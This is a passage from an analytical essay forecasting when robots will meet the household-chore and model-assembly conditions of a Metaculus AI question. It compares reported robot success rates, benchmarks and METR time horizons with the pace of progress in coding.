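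Figure's next model, Helix 2.5, has much better evidence behind it, although the test didn't include a dishwasher. In September 2026 the company tested it in 30 homes the robot had never entered, where it had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way, and somewhat more if some homes were harder than others.

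Under the scoring rules described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on the three chores in other places.

Figure's robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels in the demonstrations that 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes.

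Raising the success rate from 56% to 99% would require a gain of 4.3 in log-odds. Figure's large-scale pretraining accounts for a gain of 2.6, since a version without it scored 9%. The comparison with the bet is only approximate, because a robot can fail a trial by leaving one toy on the floor, which poses no risk to dishes.

The table compares these results with others that Rivière and Denain collected.

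| Robot and task | Success | New to the robot | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, dishwasher | One run shown | New kitchens not shown | About 40% slower than a person |
| Figure, three chores | 56% of 420 trials | Homes and objects | 1.5 minutes to tidy a room |
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Folding also shown in a new home | About 5 times slower for simple items |
| Physical Intelligence, jeans | 75% | Folding also shown in a new home | At least 10 times slower |
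| DYNA Robotics, napkins | 99.4% of about 850 | No, uniform items | 60% of human speed |
| Google DeepMind, lacing shoes | 70% easy version, 40% messy version | Other shoes not shown | About 4 times slower |

The most reliable robot in the table does the most repetitive job. DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours without human help and failed about five times. This doesn't show that the error rate is below 1%, because five failures in 850 trials give a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.2%. DYNA's robots have since folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers, and 99% of them were good enough to accept.

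Human help can hide failures when a company reports something other than the share of tasks completed. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a deployment in which a robot worked autonomously 92% of the time. It therefore did not work autonomously for almost five minutes of every hour, and the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed if nobody had stepped in. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (October 2026) reports on a company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. Such a service can work commercially with people correcting the robots, so paying customers don't prove that the robots are reliable.

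### Assembly and the model Ferrari

Published evidence suggests that robots are further from completing the Ferrari task than the dishwasher task. Of the tasks Rivière and Denain examined, the closest to the Ferrari task is assembling IKEA furniture the robot has not trained on. In February 2026 they placed it in their lowest category, "early research stage". In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held wooden planks in position for a shelf, but it could handle only one kind of plank, and a person drove all the screws.

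Robots are much closer to performing some of the individual steps. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel and removed them. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to insert connectors on flexible cables, which twist and sag, and says they are 99% reliable and about as fast as a person. If one robot could perform each of the imaginary assembly's 200 steps with 99% reliability, it would finish 13% of its attempts and would probably succeed within five or six tries.

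But CATL's robots repeat one operation in a factory designed around it. A model car requires many different operations with small parts, and the robot has to work out their order from written instructions. Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer the main obstacle for robots generally. Transfer is the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, and they found little evidence of it for precise work such as inserting a key or threading a lace.

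A developer might get around this by training a robot on the Ferrari kit. The wording doesn't explicitly rule that out, although it requires "general robotic capabilities", with the car as an example. A sufficiently similar demonstration would also count, so the first success may come on another model kit, and judges would then have to decide whether that kit is similar enough.

### Independent tests

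Companies choose which robot videos to publish, and outsiders usually can't reproduce the results. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep adding new models, and nothing like Chatbot Arena.

Careful testing on real robots takes a lot of labour. In the test described in *introducing phail*, a robot arm has 30 seconds to move each item, while an operator stands by to stop it if it does something unsafe. The operator counts the successes without knowing which model is running. Anyone can check the results against a video and the robot's records.

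Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks in its Robot Intelligence Index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the two highest-ranked systems were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general language models that control robots by writing code. But on RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks.

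Scores are not high in simulation either. By 1 December 2026 the Chinese company Manifold AI (not the prediction market) had taken first place on the main RoboDojo-Sim leaderboard with an average success rate of 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Benchmark designers choose tasks that are hard for current robots, so 36% doesn't mean that robots fail two-thirds of ordinary chores. But no independent result on a comparably varied task is close to the 99% that the dishwashing threshold requires.

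### Whether robotics is slower than coding

AI can be less capable in one domain than in another and still improve there just as quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the best-known attempt to compare the pace of progress across domains in a single unit, estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for coding, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

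Tesla's horizon took about 20 months to double. METR took the average distance drivers covered before they had to take over, as reported by users of a tracking website, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures come at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between failures multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that averages 100 minutes between interventions has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

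The 20-month figure shows that one important physical skill improved far more slowly than coding up to mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about robotics as a whole. Drivers may use the software mainly on roads where they trust it, which would bias the data. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate a horizon. Driving also doesn't test the ability to handle objects, which a household robot needs.

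METR's method would be hard to apply to handling objects, because it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. Turning a key takes a person seconds, yet it is one of the more difficult things Physical Intelligence's robot has done. METR found the same problem with questions about videos, where the length of the video hardly affected the success rate, and left those questions out of its main comparison.

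A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to a 99% threshold. If a robot fails at a constant rate, doing a four-minute chore with 99% reliability requires a 50% horizon of 4.6 hours. Under the logistic curve METR uses for software, with its typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the same chore requires a 50% horizon of about 13.5 hours, roughly three times as long, even though the two assumptions agree at 50% reliability.

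The odds of success on a fixed set of tasks are a rougher but more widely available measure. METR's latest software horizons double every 3.6 months, and with the same slope, the odds of success on any one task double about every 4.2 months. For Tesla, the odds of completing a short drive double whenever the distance between interventions does. Playground projects that the one-in-ten result on RoboDojo-RC would rise within a year to about a quarter at the pace of the past two years, or to about nine in ten at the pace since September.

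| Tasks | Time for the odds of success to double |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fitted trend | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, 2026 pace | 4.2 months |
| RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, two-year pace | 7.6 months |
| RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, pace since September 2026 | 1.9 months |
| Tesla's self-driving software, to mid-2025 | 20 months |

By this measure, robots that handle objects have improved more slowly than coding systems over two years: their odds took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long to double. However, the RoboDojo-RC rows come from projections rather than past scores on those tasks, and the tasks in each row differ so much that the comparison is reliable only for large gaps.

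The two-year average also combines a slow period with a very fast one. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores π0, Physical Intelligence's model from October 2024. Those odds rose only 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. During the slower year, the systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks. At that year's pace, the 7.6 months in the table would be about 14 months, more than three times the figure for METR's software tasks.

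Most of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days of each other, while models built for robots stayed on the slower trend. Estimating a pace from two releases is as risky here as it was for METR's time horizons. Progress was slower in driving than in coding until mid-2025, and slower in handling objects until August 2026. Three months of data are too few to show whether robotics still moves more slowly than coding.

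### What slows robots down

Language models learned from internet text, but nobody had a comparable record of robots at work. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of data from the mobile robots used in its experiments, together with data from other robots and the web. Without the data from robots in many other homes, the success rate in familiar settings fell from 83% to 57%, and the share of instructions the robot followed in unfamiliar settings fell from 94% to 33%.

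That experiment supports both sides of the argument, because scarce data held robots back but the remedy doesn't have to be data from the same robot. Figure now collects recordings of people doing everyday tasks, and 腾讯科技 reports that the collection grows by about 35 minutes every second. At that rate, it gains 400 hours in under 12 minutes. Pretraining on these recordings raised the success rate in the 30 homes from 9% to 56%, with the same chore-specific data, model design and evaluation. This is the strongest evidence that larger datasets can close part of the gap.

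The best language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 for each successful completion of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. At a success rate of one in ten, each attempt takes roughly 3 minutes and $12, so 300 attempts would cost about $3,500, not counting pay for someone to reset the objects. The earlier estimate for running an old language model once on all 3,000 interview-level APPS problems was $24. The cost of robot trials is not prohibitive, but a robot also can't practise on thousands of problems at the same time, as a coding model can.

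Simulation helps with some skills. Figure trained Helix 02's balance controller entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments, and it worked on real robots. Object-handling skills transfer less easily from simulation. According to a profile of a robot-testing start-up on Y Combinator's website, models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world.

**Contact and touch.** A robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Cameras also often fail when the robot needs them most. In the Robot Olympics, the thin plastic bag that the robot had to open blocked its wrist cameras, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. Figure has added palm cameras to its robots, along with fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, for tasks such as picking a single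 pill out of a box.

**Hardware.** The same article mentions a robot that couldn't handle shirt sleeves because its gripper was too wide, a problem better software won't fix. Physical Intelligence's researchers still think that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Figure's experiment supports their view, since both versions of the model ran on the same robot. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, but the number of robots matters little for these thresholds because one good robot could assemble the Ferrari.

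A program can run the tests for a coding problem within seconds, so developers can train models on millions of graded attempts. By contrast, a person usually has to check whether a robot has folded a towel or tidied a room properly. Vision models could do some of this checking, but their mistakes would add errors to the training signal.

Slow response times also hold back general language models on physical tasks. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model needs to issue about 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints in real time. Current models issue one every few seconds. Although the researchers paused the simulation while the models were thinking, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

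A general model can avoid the problem by leaving the fast movements to other software. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' (2026) *HomeBody*, GPT Astra directs a humanoid around a kitchen it has never seen by choosing from a library of skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. It keeps track of where objects are and changes its plan when an action fails. Skills can also transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, though it had learned to fold only on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

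Businesses still find it hard to apply robotics. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers and gave them a way to upload their own data and adapt a model to each application (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Two weeks later, Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) quoted the company as saying that "Real-world robotic applications are not easy." Customers would not need to supply the data if general models could already do the job in any workplace.

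### Why coding scores don't convert into robot scores

Predicting a robotics result from SWE-bench requires systems with scores on both, just as estimating o3's APPS score required systems with scores on both benchmarks. Most robot models have no coding score because they can't write code. Language models that control robots are the exception, and Playground compares 21 of them. Those that score higher on 13 coding benchmarks usually also rank higher at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81).

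The relationship is strong, but it underpredicted the models that mattered most. Playground fitted a trend to models released before October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above it. Every 400 points on the index multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by 10, so a forecast from coding scores would have underestimated Astra's odds by a factor of nine. For Claude Fable 5.2, the factor was three.

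The gain in robot rating that accompanies a given coding improvement also differs greatly between companies. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by only 70. For each point of coding improvement, the robot rating thus rose about 13 times as much in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Playground suspects that some developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, which a coding benchmark can't measure.

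The result also depends on how the model controls the robot. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but when Berman and colleagues had it move a simulated arm directly, it completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, the best result of any model they tested. Models did far better when they supervised software already trained to move the arm, although this combination was still somewhat worse than the trained software alone. A forecast that names the model but not the method of control could therefore be too high or too low.

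### The slowest condition sets the date

If a threshold has several conditions, AI reaches it only when it meets the last of them:

date of the threshold = latest date among its conditions

The bet's outcome depended on the second milestone to be met, so mathematics alone settled it, and Barnett lost despite probably being right about dishwashers. The Metaculus question, by contrast, requires all four of its conditions, so it will stay open until a robot builds the model Ferrari or something similar, unless a developer or the panel declares that an existing system could do it.

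The chance of meeting every condition by a given date can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives robotics a 60% chance by the end of 2029, the conversation test 90%, and MMLU and APPS 95% each. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 49%. If they tend to be met or missed together, it can be as high as 60%.

Greater confidence about coding barely changes this forecast. Raising the APPS probability from 95% to 100% lifts the joint chance from 49% to 51%, while raising robotics from 60% to 80% lifts it to 65%. A forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on robotics, even though coding has far more data.

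The median Metaculus forecast for the whole question is April 2030. If the forecasters' views are consistent, they give at least a 50% chance that by then a robot will have met the Ferrari condition, or someone will have credibly judged it able to. That would be fast progress from a robot that holds planks while a person turns the screws. But one success is enough to meet the condition, and the Robot Olympics show how quickly developers can get a first success on tasks that experts expected to take years.

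Ånestrand was therefore probably right that robotics is the limiting condition. The requirement for a single "unified" system could still push the date past the first successful assembly. Until recently, the best robots ran on specialised models that could not have answered MMLU questions or solved APPS problems. Now general language models lead Playground's index, which makes it more likely that one system will pass every test. If such a model builds the Ferrari by calling on separately trained motor skills, as in HomeBody, the judges will have to decide whether that is one system or the kind of bundle the question excludes.
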